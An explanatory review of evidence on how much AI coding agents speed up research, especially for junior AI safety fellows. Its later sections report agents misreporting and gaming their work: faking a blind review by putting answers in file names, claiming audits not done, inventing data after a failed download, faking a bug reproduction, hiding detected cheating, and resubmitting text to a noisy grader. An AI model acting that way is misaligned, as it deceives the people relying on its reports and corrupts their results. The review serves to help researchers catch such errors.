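Task substitution means doing extra, less valuable tasks because AI has made them faster to do. It is the main reason speed uplift can far exceed value uplift. METR (2026) gives the example of a software engineer who works eight hours a day and completes four documents and four code changes, each taking an hour. AI then halves the time for a code change but doesn't speed up documents. The engineer still splits the day evenly between the two, and now completes four documents and eight code changes.

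The engineer could now do the old day's work in six hours instead of eight, a 1.33x gain. The new day's work would once have taken 12 hours instead of eight, a 1.5x gain. METR shows that, under some simplifying assumptions, the gain in value lies between these two figures, depending on how well extra code makes up for missing documents. If the value of a day is the square root of the product of documents and code changes, as METR supposes for illustration, the gain is 1.41x.

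The gap between these measures widens as the speed-up grows. In a second example, a code change that used to take five hours now takes one. The engineer is 1.67 times as fast measured by the old day's tasks and 3 times as fast measured by the new day's, while the gain in value is 2.24x. Cunningham and Whitfill (2026) prove the general result in *Formal Uplift* and also describe the worst case, which METR calls a Cadillac task: something a person would never have done when it took so long but does often once it's quick. One of the two researchers started building personal apps when a Claude model could produce a working one from a single request. Each would once have taken months and now took minutes, so the gain was enormous by the new-task measure, though the apps weren't worth much to him.

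METR's transcripts also contained Cadillac tasks. For one staff member, three and a half of eight code changes (one counted as half) were work that person wouldn't have done without AI. These changes made up about 47% of the hours that the time-savings estimate assumed the work would take by hand. In an internal survey, Anthropic's staff estimated that 27% of their Claude-assisted work wouldn't have been done without AI.

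Cunningham and Whitfill reason that if someone wasn't doing a task before, its value must have been low relative to the time it took. That's right, but it doesn't tell us much when the task would have taken very long. A fellow with ten weeks would never have started an experiment that needed six months of coding, even if the result was worth four months of work. If an agent cuts the coding to a week, the fellow gains a lot from a task that nobody used to attempt. People also rarely built dashboards to look at their data, which is METR's example of a low-value task for a researcher, and a transcript wouldn't show which of the two tasks was worth more.

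The ordering of the three measures also depends on people knowing where AI helps and spending their time accordingly. METR's first trial suggests that they often don't know this. A fellow who wrongly believes that an agent saves time on a task will keep using it for that task, and the gain in value could then fall below the lowest of the three figures.

### What 349 technical workers said

To measure value directly, METR surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, including 129 academics and PhD students, 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 48 founders and managers. METR asked them one question about speed and three about value, defined as what "you, your team or your leadership would find valuable". One of the value questions was how many people with the same skills, but without AI, the team would have to hire to replace the respondent.

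The median respondent reported working 3 times as fast with AI, while the medians on the three value questions ranged from 1.4x to 2x. Median answers to the same value question were 1.3x for March 2025 and 2x for March 2026, with a forecast of 2.5x for March 2027.

METR had expected a larger gap between speed and value. Its researchers give the example of an academic who spends a tenth of the week building a website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. This would be a speed uplift of 3.9x, even if the website hardly mattered.

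The respondents resemble safety researchers more than open-source programmers do, since more than half were academics, students or researchers. But they had been programming for 12 years on average, so they were not beginners. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and those who did may have unusually strong views about AI. There are also reasons to think they overstated their gains. METR checked the seven people who answered 10x or more on at least two value questions. It could see public work from two of them, and was confident that both had exaggerated. The median answer for March 2025 also implies that people were getting a third more done at the time of METR's first trial, which found that AI slowed people down. However, the trial's 16 programmers were a different and more specialised group.

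METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group. They may have been more accurate because they knew about the first trial, they may have over-corrected for it, or they may do work that agents help with less. METR leans weakly towards the first explanation. Any of the three would make the survey's headline figures a poor guide to safety research. If METR's staff are better judges, everyone else's figures are too high, and if their work is different, other safety researchers' work probably differs in the same way.

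On the other side, the median respondent said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI tools for a month. METR considers this weak evidence, partly because employers, not employees, get most of the benefit.

### Anthropic's 12x and METR's 2x

Self-reports from inside the AI companies are higher still. The surveys that Anthropic published with its Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 models had fewer than 20 respondents each. In a review of an Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) concluded that the company's survey provided little evidence about the level of risk because of its size, its wording and the difficulty of answering such questions. When Anthropic later put the gain from its Mythos model at about 4x, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* questioned the figure and argued that a third party should survey employees, managers or leaders instead.

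Code output is a less subjective measure. Anthropic said that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged (added to its shared code) eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Thomas Kwa of METR applied several standard economic models to that figure, and in every one, coding agents alone made researchers more than twice as productive (Kwa, 2026). The square-root rule from METR's example shows why. If researchers still spend half their time on code and produce eight times as much of it, the value of their work rises by the square root of eight, or about 2.8x.

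A commenter on Kwa's note argued that if half of researchers' time before agents went on other work, and every piece of useful code needed its share of that work, then useful code output could at most double, even if writing code took no time. An eightfold rise would mean either that code is less tightly tied to the other work or that much of the extra code isn't useful. Kwa's result assumes that the new lines are as good and as concise as the old ones. He says that others at METR disagree with his conclusion.

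The best evidence on the whole company comes from METR, which spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026 with access to staff and much internal data. METR's central estimate in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on November 5, is that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR wouldn't be surprised by a true figure of 1.3x or 3x. METR attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI and is confident that faster growth in training compute is not the cause. According to the blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's team had not expected to find much acceleration, which is a reason to take the result seriously.

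The estimate is still hard to check because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranges from 1.1x to 2.9x depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4x when other companies' models are included.

The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that, over the same period, Anthropic employees using the company's best internal model said they were around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double what they had said a few months earlier. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR called these informal Slack polls very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and because speeding up individuals doesn't necessarily speed up the company as much.

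The 12x and the 2x could both be right. METR guesses that people answering Anthropic's surveys think about the tasks they do now, including those that AI made quick. And if the 12x applied to only 55% of the old work, the formula would give 2x overall. This is only an illustration, since a company's progress also depends on its computing power and how well its teams work together.

METR's estimate applies best to safety work whose results can be scored and probably overstates the gain on fuzzier questions. Anthropic's staff also have access to unreleased models and far bigger budgets than fellows do.

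### More code, but few extra releases

Software companies offer another check, because researchers can count their releases. According to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI tools raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads. If downloads are a fair measure of what users wanted, the extra releases were worth less than the old ones.

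*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) used records of 300 million work events at 718 firms, covering code changes, task lists and calendars, to compare firms that adopted AI tools earlier with firms that adopted them later. After firms introduced agents, lines of code rose by 30% and proposed code changes by 23%, according to UA.News' *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases*. But the number of tasks and major features completed did not change by a statistically significant amount, and neither did the size of those tasks.

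The code was waiting for review. TechRadar's *AI agents are great at writing new code* reports that the average time between proposing a change and merging it rose from 7.03 to 10.48 days. Reviewers asked for corrections nearly twice as often, and the share of employees doing reviews went up by 14%. Most firms used AI for some reviewing, but people still wrote more than three quarters of the review comments.

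The data come from commercial software firms and end in March 2026, before the strongest current models were released. But a fellowship has a similar arrangement, with the mentor as the reviewer, so a fellow's extra experiments may just wait for the mentor to review them.

Extra output can add less review work in research than in software, because each code change needs its own review but many experimental runs can feed a single result. A fellow who uses agents to go from thirty runs to three hundred by adding models and random seeds to the same experiment still gives the mentor only one plot to review, and a more convincing one. If the fellow instead starts ten separate small experiments, the mentor has ten plots to judge, and most will probably wait for review.

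## Do juniors gain more from AI coding tools than seniors do?

The value of a fellow's extra experiments depends partly on how well the fellow uses the tools, and the evidence on whether experience helps seems contradictory. In trials of code completion, less experienced programmers gained the most. But hiring managers told MATS in late 2025 that seniors use agents far better than juniors do, and data from agent users give that view some support.

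If the trials are the better guide, AI tools bring a fellow closer to a mentor's level and make each junior a better investment. If the managers are right, the tools widen the gap, and a senior with a few agents may have little use for a junior. None of these studies compared junior with senior safety researchers. They sampled freelance programmers, staff at large companies and users of one commercial code editor, so the answer depends largely on which of these groups most resembles people working on a safety project.

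### Code completion helped beginners most

*The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2023) reports a trial of GitHub Copilot in May and June 2022, just before it went on general sale. The researchers hired 95 professional programmers through the freelancing site Upwork and asked them to write a simple web server in JavaScript as fast as they could. They randomly chose 45 to have access to Copilot, and the other 50 worked without it. The server had to pass 12 automatic tests, and pay ranged from $20 to $160 depending on speed.

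Thirty-five people in each group finished. Those with Copilot took 71 minutes on average, compared with 161 for those without it, which is 55.8% less time (95% confidence interval 21% to 89%). Three of the four researchers worked for Microsoft or its subsidiary GitHub, which makes Copilot.

The result on experience is much less certain than the average effect. Each extra year of professional coding cut the time that Copilot saved by about eight minutes, but if experience made no difference, chance alone would produce a pattern this strong about 6% of the time. The analysis also estimated the effects of eight characteristics from only about 70 people. Programmers aged 25 to 44 and those who coded for more hours a day also gained more, and both results were statistically stronger. The person who gained most was therefore a little older than a typical beginner, had taken up programming recently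 and did a lot of it.

*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) studied a far larger sample of programmers doing their ordinary jobs. Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer each gave a random group of programmers access to Copilot in 2022 or 2023, while the rest waited. Among the 4,867 programmers in the three experiments, those who used Copilot completed 26% more pull requests a week. A pull request is a proposed code change that a colleague reviews before it joins the company's software.

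The 26% estimate is imprecise, with a 95% interval of roughly 6% to 46%. The estimates were 27% at Microsoft, 18% at Accenture and 54% at the third company, and only Microsoft's was clearly different from zero. Accenture had abandoned an earlier trial when it laid off 42% of the participants. That trial's estimate of −39% was too noisy to mean much, but including it lowers the overall estimate to 21%.

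Only Microsoft supplied hire dates and job levels. Recent hires, people in junior posts and people who had been completing fewer pull requests all gained more from Copilot than their colleagues did. Cui and colleagues call this evidence suggestive. Some of the difference comes from adoption, because the comparison covers everyone who was offered Copilot, whether or not they used it. By the end of the data, about 82% of recent hires had tried it, against 72% of longer-serving staff. If every user had gained the same 26%, output would have risen by about 21% among recent hires and 19% among the others, so adoption alone would produce only a small gap.

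### Experienced people accept more of what agents write

Suproteem Sarkar, who teaches finance and applied AI at the University of Chicago, studied tens of thousands of users of Cursor, the code editor that most of the programmers in METR's first trial used. *The productivity impact of coding agents* (Schulz, 2025), Cursor's own account of the study, reports that juniors were more likely to accept suggested completions and seniors more likely to accept code from the agent. The acceptance rate for the agent's code rose by about 6% of its average with each standard deviation of extra experience. If the average user accepts 50 of every 100 edits, a user one standard deviation more experienced accepts about 53.

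The difference is small, and accepting code is not the same as benefiting from it. A junior might reject more edits because they asked for the wrong thing or because they were being careful. Schulz, who had expected juniors to accept more, suggests that experienced people may give the agent better instructions and context, be more confident in judging its code, or hand it better-defined tasks. If better-defined tasks are the main reason, seniors may just be giving agents easier work and are not necessarily more skilled with them. Sarkar also found that experienced users were more likely to plan before asking for code, which better fits the explanation that they give better instructions.

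*One Developer Is All You Need* (Vilas Boas, Pinto and colleagues, 2026) is a case study of an engineer at the Brazilian bank Itaú Unibanco who had more than eight years of experience, four of them with the bank's own systems. The bank had planned a digital-signature product for a team of four. The engineer built it alone in nine weeks, half the planned time, with AI agents writing the specifications and most of the code. The engineer reviewed the code that contained business rules and let an agent write routine infrastructure code unsupervised. About 90% of the AI-written code needed no structural changes.

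The most common cause of rework was undocumented agreements between the bank's older systems, which an agent could not have known about. Vilas Boas and colleagues conclude that the agents multiplied the engineer's expertise, because the engineer knew the bank well enough to do the checking that the missing teammates would have done. This is one project, the engineer was also one of the researchers, and no junior did the same job with the same agents. Still, it is a clear example of displacement, since three people who would have worked on the project did not.

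### What a review of 45 papers found

*Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund, 2026) reviews 45 papers on coding assistants, most of them about professional programmers. Of the 27 papers that set out to measure productivity, only six discussed how the results varied with programming experience. Five of these suggest that juniors gain more. For seniors, these papers report results ranging from smaller gains to no significant effect to a fall in productivity, and one found that only experienced people benefited.

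Even the finding about juniors has less support than five papers would normally provide. One of the five, METR's first trial, studied 16 programmers who were all experienced, so it cannot show directly what juniors gain. Another, the trial by Peng and colleagues, found a borderline result on experience.

The review gives a reason to be careful with hiring managers' impressions too, such as the impression that seniors are far better with agents. Among results based on perceptions, 71% favoured the tools, compared with 55% of results based on objective measurements.

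"Junior" also means different things in different studies, usually few years of programming, a short time at the company or a low job grade. A junior safety researcher could easily have spent five years as a software engineer. That is about as much experience as the average participant in Peng and colleagues' study, who had been coding for six years. Some of that researcher's mentors may have written little code in recent years.

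### Why the results differ

The kind of tool explains much of whether juniors or seniors gain more. With code completion, the programmer already knows what the next few lines should do, and the tool saves them the time of looking up how to write it. Beginners save more because they look things up more often. To use an agent, a person has to describe a whole task, including what could go wrong, and then judge the finished work. Experience helps with both. Sarkar's data are the best evidence for this explanation, because both kinds of tool were in the same editor, and acceptance rose with experience for agents but fell for completion.

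Code completion is also a shrinking part of what AI coding tools do. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, the study of software releases that MIT Sloan described, compares successive generations of tools using data on more than 100,000 programmers. Code completion raised coding activity by 40%, adding interactive agents brought the total rise to 140%, and adding autonomous agents brought it to 180%. Both trials in which juniors gained more tested only code completion.

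Juniors' larger gains seem to depend less on short, clearly defined tasks than one might expect. Peng and colleagues set a task that took an hour or two, with complete instructions and 12 tests to show when the work was finished. The Microsoft programmers were doing their normal jobs over several months, and juniors still gained more than seniors. But companies tend to give juniors smaller and clearer tasks, so the Microsoft trial doesn't settle what would happen if a junior had to work out what to build.

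A bigger problem is that the researchers counted pull requests, which gives a junior's small bug fix the same weight as a senior's redesign of a whole system. The count also leaves out the time seniors spend on design and review, including the extra reviewing that often falls to them. One paper in the review by Wittig and colleagues reports that experienced programmers became less productive and attributes this to extra maintenance work. Juniors' gains and seniors' losses could therefore come from the same change.

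The measures of quality are mixed. At Microsoft, the share of reviewers who approved a pull request rose by about 10% among people using Copilot, but other measures, such as the number of comments and the time to approval, showed no clear change. At Accenture, the share of compilations that succeeded fell by 17%. These averages combine juniors and seniors, so they don't show whether juniors' extra work was as good as their earlier work.

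Knowing the codebase can increase or reduce the gain from AI tools. Assistants slowed down the programmers studied by Becker and colleagues partly because those programmers already knew the code well. The Itaú engineer also knew the existing systems well but gained a great deal, because someone still has to tell the agent about the old systems and spot when it has misunderstood them. On a fellowship, where the codebase matters less, a junior is more likely to lack knowledge of the research, such as which datasets have known flaws or which results nobody has managed to reproduce.

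Skill with the tools is a separate factor, and juniors may have more of it. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *Cursor makes developers less effective?*, only one programmer in METR's first trial had more than 50 hours' experience with Cursor, and that person worked 38% faster with AI. One person's result is weak evidence, but the papers in the systematic review also mostly link experience with the tools to larger gains.

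In the Cognitive Revolution interview, Ryan Kidd argued that young applicants have an edge because the tools are too new for anyone to have a long head start, and because people in some established jobs have not been using Claude Code every day. But he also said that demand for experienced people is huge, and that fellows who arrive at MATS with research experience do much better on average than those with less. That comparison isn't about AI tools, but a fellow can be excellent with agents and still struggle with research.

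Juniors can also lose their lead in tool skill quickly, because a senior can learn to run several agents in a few weeks, while a junior needs far longer to acquire a senior's judgement. Seniors at AI companies also get more practice, because they can run far more agents than a fellow can afford.

### Does an agent add to a person's work or multiply it?

*Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research*, a short online post, describes two models of how AI could contribute to the alignment field as a whole. In the additive model, solving alignment takes a certain amount of research, and only the combined total from people and AI matters. In the multiplicative model, people become managers of AI "grad students". Progress then depends on how well people can direct and judge the AI's work, so the better they understand the subject, the more they get from each agent.

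The same distinction applies to individuals. Suppose a junior and a senior can each run ten experiments a month without agents. Two of the junior's experiments and six of the senior's are useful, because the senior picks better questions and catches more mistakes.

In the additive model, an agent adds the same number of useful experiments a month whoever uses it. If it adds six, the junior goes from two to eight and the senior from six to 12.

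In the multiplicative model, the agent runs the experiments, but the person still chooses them and checks the results. If a junior and a senior can each now run 40 experiments a month, and the share that are useful stays at 20% for the junior and 60% for the senior, the junior gets eight useful experiments and the senior gets 24.

| Useful experiments a month | Junior | Senior | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
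| Without an agent | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| Additive | 8 | 12 | 4 |
| Multiplicative | 8 | 24 | 16 |

Part of the apparent contradiction arises because trials report percentage gains, not absolute ones. In the additive case, the junior's output quadruples and the senior's only doubles, so a trial would show juniors gaining more. In the multiplicative case, both people's output quadruples, so a trial would show no difference, even though the senior has gained 18 useful experiments and the junior six. In an intermediate case where the senior goes from six useful experiments to 18, the junior still has the larger percentage gain and the senior the larger absolute gain, so either could correctly be said to gain more.

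Training is also worth different amounts in the two models. If a mentor helps the junior get three useful results from every ten experiments instead of two, the junior gains one extra useful result a month without agents. With agents, the gain is still one in the additive model but four in the multiplicative model. The post applies this point to the field, and suggests that research experience gained now will be worth ten times as much later, when people can use it to direct AI systems.

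For research, the evidence favours the additive model when a problem has a trustworthy score, and the multiplicative model when it doesn't. Starting Chen and colleagues' agents from a human idea made no measurable difference, so the person's skill at that step added nothing. In the Princeton test, which had no score, the agents lacked judgement, and a person who supplied it could have made the rest of the agents' work more valuable. Many alignment questions also lack a trustworthy score, so the multiplicative model probably describes a typical safety project better.

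That evidence is indirect, because nobody has given the same agents and the same research question to juniors and seniors and compared the results.

One reply to the post extends the multiplicative idea by calling language models a "competence multiplier" that can act on negative numbers. The commenter finds models useful only for questions they can almost answer already, because a model usually gives several convincing wrong answers before the right one. In the example, suppose that each useless experiment cancels half the value of a useful one, because a mentor has to find out what went wrong. Without agents, the junior's two useful experiments and eight useless ones add up to a net loss of two. Agents increase that loss to eight and the senior's net gain from four to 16.

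Another reply is that skill in supervising AI probably won't remain a bottleneck for long. If agents learn to pick good experiments and catch their own mistakes, the share of their results that are useful will depend less on who supervises them, and research will move towards the additive model. Agents are improving quickly enough to make this plausible, though judgement is still their weakest skill.

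Even if the multiplicative model is right, a senior's advantage with agents doesn't mean a team should do without juniors. The senior in the example has to spend the whole month to get 24 useful experiments, and most seniors also have to set directions and manage people. If the senior has no time to run agents, the junior still adds eight useful experiments, as long as finding them among the 40 doesn't take up the senior's month.

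## Can a junior run larger experiments with agents, and who catches the errors?

On a fellowship, the junior does most of the judging of which experiments are good, because the mentor may see the project for only an hour a week. The most detailed public account of doing this with agents comes from a fellow who was on MATS from January to March 2026. He had never used a GPU (a type of processor used to train and run models) and had no formal research experience, though he was clearly comfortable with programming tools. He used Claude Code for all his coding, which BlueDot's *Why you should vibe-code your AI safety research sprint project* also recommends for 30-hour beginner projects.

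His account is one person's report, and nobody ran the same project without agents for comparison. He also worked from about 9 a.m. until nearly midnight, with breaks, and most of the fellows he later asked said they had worked shorter hours.

### More runs in less time

At first, the fellow struggled to run enough experiments, so he started batches of runs before bed and read the results in the morning. He then noticed that 32 GPUs running for half an hour use the same 16 GPU-hours as two GPUs running for eight hours. Providers charge by the GPU-hour, so the two cost about the same, and MATS was paying. He switched to 32 GPUs and got results in half an hour.

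The thirty runs of the medical-advice project would fit this pattern if each took half an hour. A junior with two GPUs would get one set of results a night, and a bug in the evaluation program would set the project back a whole day. With thirty GPUs, the junior could find the bug, fix it and rerun everything before lunch. This works only if the runs don't depend on each other. One very long training run is much harder to split across machines.

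Most of that speed-up came from money and rented hardware, and a well-funded fellow could have done the same before coding agents existed. The agent wrote the training and evaluation code, which let someone who had never used a GPU run large batches within a twelve-week programme. That fits the enlargement hypothesis, but a selective programme had chosen him, and he might have learned quickly without the agent.

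The same convenience can remove work that juniors used to get. Machine-learning researcher Dimitris Papailiopoulos, quoted in Willison (2026), used to explore a new idea by putting something together himself or asking a student to run a quick test. He now gives the question to Claude Code and gets a first answer after a few days of GPU time, without involving anyone else.

### What MATS's compute budgets show

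MATS pays for its fellows' computing, and its allowance has risen quickly. In early 2026 the allowance was $1,000 a week for each fellow, and MATS planned to double it for the next cohort to encourage more ambitious projects. It advertised $8,000 a month for autumn 2026, about the same as the planned $2,000 a week. For the cohort starting in January 2027, it offers up to $16,000 a month on technical tracks and up to $8,000 on the others.

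| Cohort | Compute for each fellow | Approximate total |
|---|---|---|
| January–March 2026 | $1,000 a week | $12,000 |
| September–December 2026 | $8,000 a month | $18,000 |
| January–April 2027, technical tracks | up to $16,000 a month | up to $43,000 |

The weekly allowance for a technical fellow has nearly quadrupled in a year. Before MATS, one fellow assumed he could pay for his own experiments out of his salary, but he now thinks serious work needs funding. He and a teammate asked for $3,000 on top of their standard allowance, which would bring their total to about $27,000.

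The budgets are weaker evidence of the size of a typical project, because they are limits and a fellow with a cheap project can leave most of the money unspent. A few fellows who used reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding good outputs) had already spent more than $40,000 each in early 2026, so the new limit may mainly save such fellows from having to ask for more. MATS may also have raised it because fellows want to study larger models, or because agents cost money. At the $2,400 a day that OpenAI reported for its median researcher's agents, $16,000 would last less than a week.

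More money also doesn't make the results easier to check, and a fellow can spend it on more experiments than one person can supervise.

### Four experiments at once

The fellow usually had two Claude agents working on unrelated experiments, and sometimes a third or fourth on small jobs such as drawing graphs. When he ran four full experiments at once, all four had critical logical flaws. He thought this was because he couldn't keep four designs in his head well enough to supervise the agents.

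This is one episode, and he doesn't describe the flaws, so the four experiments could have failed for unrelated reasons. But his explanation is plausible, because the agent's reports often hid its mistakes, and someone who was only half following an experiment would have had little else to rely on.

One example was the blind review. To check that a dataset showed the behaviour he wanted, the fellow asked his agent to have a second agent read one dataset with the behaviour and one without, and try to name the behaviour without hints. His agent frequently put the answer in the file name. The second agent would be asked which behaviour was in a file called something like "examples of sycophancy", and could answer without opening it. The first agent then reported that it had done a blind review, even though it could explain what a blind review was.

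The agent also skipped much of the repetitive reading. To check 150 responses for sycophancy, for example, the fellow learned to have it write a script that sent each response to another language model. Even then, the agent often checked fewer than a tenth of them and treated the job as done. With datasets, it would look at a few examples and write as though it had audited the whole set.

This mattered because many of the datasets were weak. The agent would call a dataset good when the examples barely showed the intended behaviour, or described it instead of showing it. In the medical-advice project, for example, an answer might explain that some websites recommend dangerous doses, when the dataset needed an answer that recommended one. The agent sometimes checked by searching for words related to the behaviour, which would pass both answers. A model trained on the weak version might behave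 normally, and the team could wrongly conclude that bad medical advice doesn't cause emergent misalignment.

The fellow also found the agent quick to explain away bad results. If a test succeeded on two of four attempts, the agent might attribute the two failures to noise and declare success. Four attempts are too few to support that conclusion, because the 95% confidence interval for the success rate is about 7% to 93%, and the successes could be due to luck as easily as the failures. The agent's summaries also put green ticks next to trivial facts, such as the number of rows in a dataset, while giving little prominence to serious problems, such as those rows containing no responses.

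All of these errors made the work look better than it was, so running more of the same experiment wouldn't fix them. Extra seeds reduce random error, but three hundred runs on a weak dataset would only make the wrong answer more precise and the plot more convincing.

### Do other people see the same thing?

Inexperience might explain some of this, since a new researcher may give worse instructions. But Ryan Greenblatt, an experienced safety researcher, reports the same pattern in *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (Redwood Research, April 2026). He mostly used Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, while the fellow used 4.6 and later 4.7. Greenblatt calls the models misaligned in an everyday sense, meaning that they oversell their work, play down problems, stop early but report the task as finished, and sometimes cheat without making it clear.

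Greenblatt had agents build a dataset of multi-hop questions, which require a model to work out one fact in order to find another. For example, to name the capital of the country where someone was born, the model first has to work out the country. The first version included the intermediate fact in the question, so it didn't test what he wanted. When he asked an agent to show him some of the data, it displayed a neat sample and mentioned no problem. When he asked whether there were any issues, it immediately pointed out the flaw.

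Another time, several agents had worked separately on raising a score, and he asked one to merge their approaches. One approach had got its high score by blatant cheating. The merging agent had identified the cheating but reported it only when he asked, after he had wasted time combining and tuning the methods.

Greenblatt suspects that training has rewarded the models for seeming to succeed on tasks that are hard to grade, though he admits that some failures may just be a lack of ability. He doesn't think the models are deliberately sabotaging his work. The cause matters less to a fellow than his impression that AI output is improving faster in appearance than in quality. If that's right, a newer model could make fewer mistakes and still be harder to supervise, because the remaining mistakes would be more convincing.

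Greenblatt's use is unusual because he often leaves agents running alone for a long time on very hard problems. He expects people who work closely with an agent on ordinary software to see less of this. A fellow's project is somewhere in between, with simpler code than his but results that are just as hard to check automatically.

Goodfire's *You and Your Research Agent* reports similar problems with 2025 models. Goodfire studies the inner workings of AI systems, and all its researchers and engineers use AI tools daily. When one of its agents couldn't download a dataset, it made up data showing the trend it expected. Agents also described an F1 score of 0.5 as a meaningful signal. F1 measures how well a system picks out the right cases, from 0 to 1, and tossing a coin scores about 0.5 when half the cases are right. When a bug produced 100% accuracy, agents accepted it as a breakthrough.

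Some people have told Greenblatt that OpenAI's Codex oversells its work less than Claude does, but Codex can oversell too. In *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*, Luu describes a video in which Codex appeared to reproduce a software bug. Luu tried to reproduce the bug by hand and found that Codex had built an artificial browser environment to fake it.

Anthropic's later models still have the problem in some settings. An alignment research group gave teams of four to six Claude agents a task and a leaderboard. On one task, where a language model graded a piece of writing, the agents noticed that the grades were noisy and resubmitted almost the same text until one version got a high mark by luck. Agents running Claude Fable 5 did this, and so did agents running Opus 4.8 in a repeat. In the group's most successful run, the score had accidentally been too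 easy to max out. With nothing left to gain from it, the agents designed harder tests and did useful research.

Greenblatt thought it about 70% likely that the problems he saw would be greatly reduced within a year on work like his, and about 45% likely that they would almost disappear. But he thought similar behaviour would very likely persist on tasks that are very difficult to check, where experts often disagree and no program can verify the answer, which is the case for much of alignment research.

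### How to catch the errors

The simplest check is to read a random sample of the data. If a quarter of a dataset's examples are bad, a sample of 11 has about a 96% chance of including at least one. If only 5% are bad, a 95% chance requires about 60 examples. A fellow can read 60 short medical answers in well under an hour. The MATS fellow had his agent write a small program that displayed conversations in colour in the terminal, and said it got him to review his training data.

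The person, or a simple script, should choose the sample, because an agent may show only its best examples. When the label on each item matters, sampling can't replace reading everything. If a language model decides which of 150 responses are lies, the fellow could label 50 of them by hand before looking at the model's answers, then compare the two sets of labels. The comparison would reveal a grader that counts polite refusals as lies.

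Known-answer controls test the whole experiment at once. Before the junior measures anything new in the medical-advice project, they could run the evaluation on a model trained to lie and on one known to be honest. If the two scores are close, something is wrong with the evaluation or the code. The comparison would also catch a program that had loaded the wrong model.

Goodfire ran something like a known-answer test by accident when it asked an agent to find interesting features in a genomics model called Evo 2. Features are patterns inside the model that respond to particular kinds of input. The agent picked out one that responds to ribosomal RNA, and the result was easy to trust because Goodfire's researchers had already published the same feature. The test would be weaker if the published paper had been in the agent's training data, so this kind of test works best when the answer is private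 or the researcher has planted it.

A second AI model can also review the first one's work. Goodfire uses "critic" agents, some of which review an experiment after it finishes while others watch for shortcuts as it runs. In one case, GPT-5 found an error in experiment code written by Claude Sonnet 4. This kind of review takes little human time, so a junior may be tempted to rely on it.

Redwood Research gives several reasons not to let an agent set up its own review. Agents that launch their own reviewers sometimes give them softer instructions, which is close to what happened with the MATS fellow's file names. A persuasive write-up can convince a reviewer that the work succeeded, occasionally even when the reviewer was told to look for the exact kind of cheating that took place. Reviewers also miss much more cheating if nobody tells them what to look for. So the junior should write the reviewer's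 instructions, name the likely errors, and give the reviewer the code and data without the first agent's summary.

Using many reviewers doesn't solve this either, because they can miss the same errors. In a small experiment on how models handle uncertainty, a researcher had Claude Opus 4.6 design the test, write the code and collect 400 responses, then had eight copies of the agent evaluate 50 each. A data problem affected 68% of the runs, which would have been about 34 responses in an average batch, but only one of the eight evaluators flagged it. The researcher spent about two hours on the project, partly catching errors like this one.

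Asking the agent directly takes even less effort. Saponati reports that agents often admit to tricks or unstated assumptions when asked whether they are sure about their work. butanium's published standing instructions for their coding agent include a "mantra" to repeat before it starts to code, beginning "I must not hide failures". Asking the agent whether it is sure is worth doing after every experiment, but it can only report problems it is able to notice, so if it doesn't know a dataset is weak, it will say the dataset is fine.

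A log of mistakes would also have helped the MATS fellow. He repeated some errors when setting up experiments, each time thinking he wouldn't make them again, and had to rerun otherwise sound work. The log could also be included in the instructions for each new reviewer.

### Is attention now the limit?

All these checks take the junior's time, so running fewer experiments in parallel also helps catch errors. Goodfire similarly concluded that verification by its own staff is the main bottleneck to scaling up experiments run by agents.

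Vella and Blincoe (2026), in *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering*, found a similar shift among professional software engineers. They surveyed 158 engineers in October 2024 and 101 in April 2025, of whom 95 answered both surveys. In the second survey, 82% said they spent less time writing code with AI and only 2% said they spent more. The 95 who answered both surveys shifted towards spending a larger share of their time reviewing, testing and debugging. Vella and Blincoe call much of the new work "supervisory engineering": directing the AI, evaluating its output and correcting it.

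This supervision seems tiring. The share of engineers who said AI had worsened their concentration, mental effort or feedback on their work rose from 14% to 27% in six months, although 84% said in both surveys that it made them more productive. One participant said that junior colleagues left alone with AI sometimes went much further with the wrong solution to the wrong problem.

The evidence is indirect for safety research. The answers are self-reports from people who had kept using the tools. Only 13% of respondents were juniors, and most respondents used coding assistants rather than the later agents. The evidence does show the change starting before agents became common, and agents should push it further because they write more of the code.

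Suppose a junior fellow has 48 hours a week for experiments, and each new experiment takes two hours to specify, 16 to code, four to check and two to interpret. The fellow can do two a week. If an agent does all the coding, each experiment takes the fellow eight hours, so the limit rises to six a week. A faster coding agent would not raise it further, but better checking methods that halved the checking time would raise it to eight.

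The fellow could also skip the checks and run 12 experiments. This is the main danger, because for a while 12 unchecked experiments look twice as productive as six checked ones. The MATS fellow's four simultaneous experiments seem to be a mild version of this.

As with a mentor's review time, the limit is on the number of different experiments, not the number of runs. This is why moving to 32 GPUs worked for the MATS fellow but moving to four experiments didn't. Goodfire suggests another use for many agents, giving several of them the same open-ended question. The agents usually try different approaches, so agreement between them is some evidence that a result is real, and the researcher has only one question to keep in mind. Agreement is weaker evidence if the agents share a flawed dataset.

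The programmer Simon Willison (2025) describes a similar limit outside research. He was sceptical about running several agents because he could barely review the output of one. He later found more and more tasks to hand off in parallel, but he could still focus on reviewing only one significant change at a time. The MATS fellow's arrangement of two main experiments plus a few small jobs is similar.

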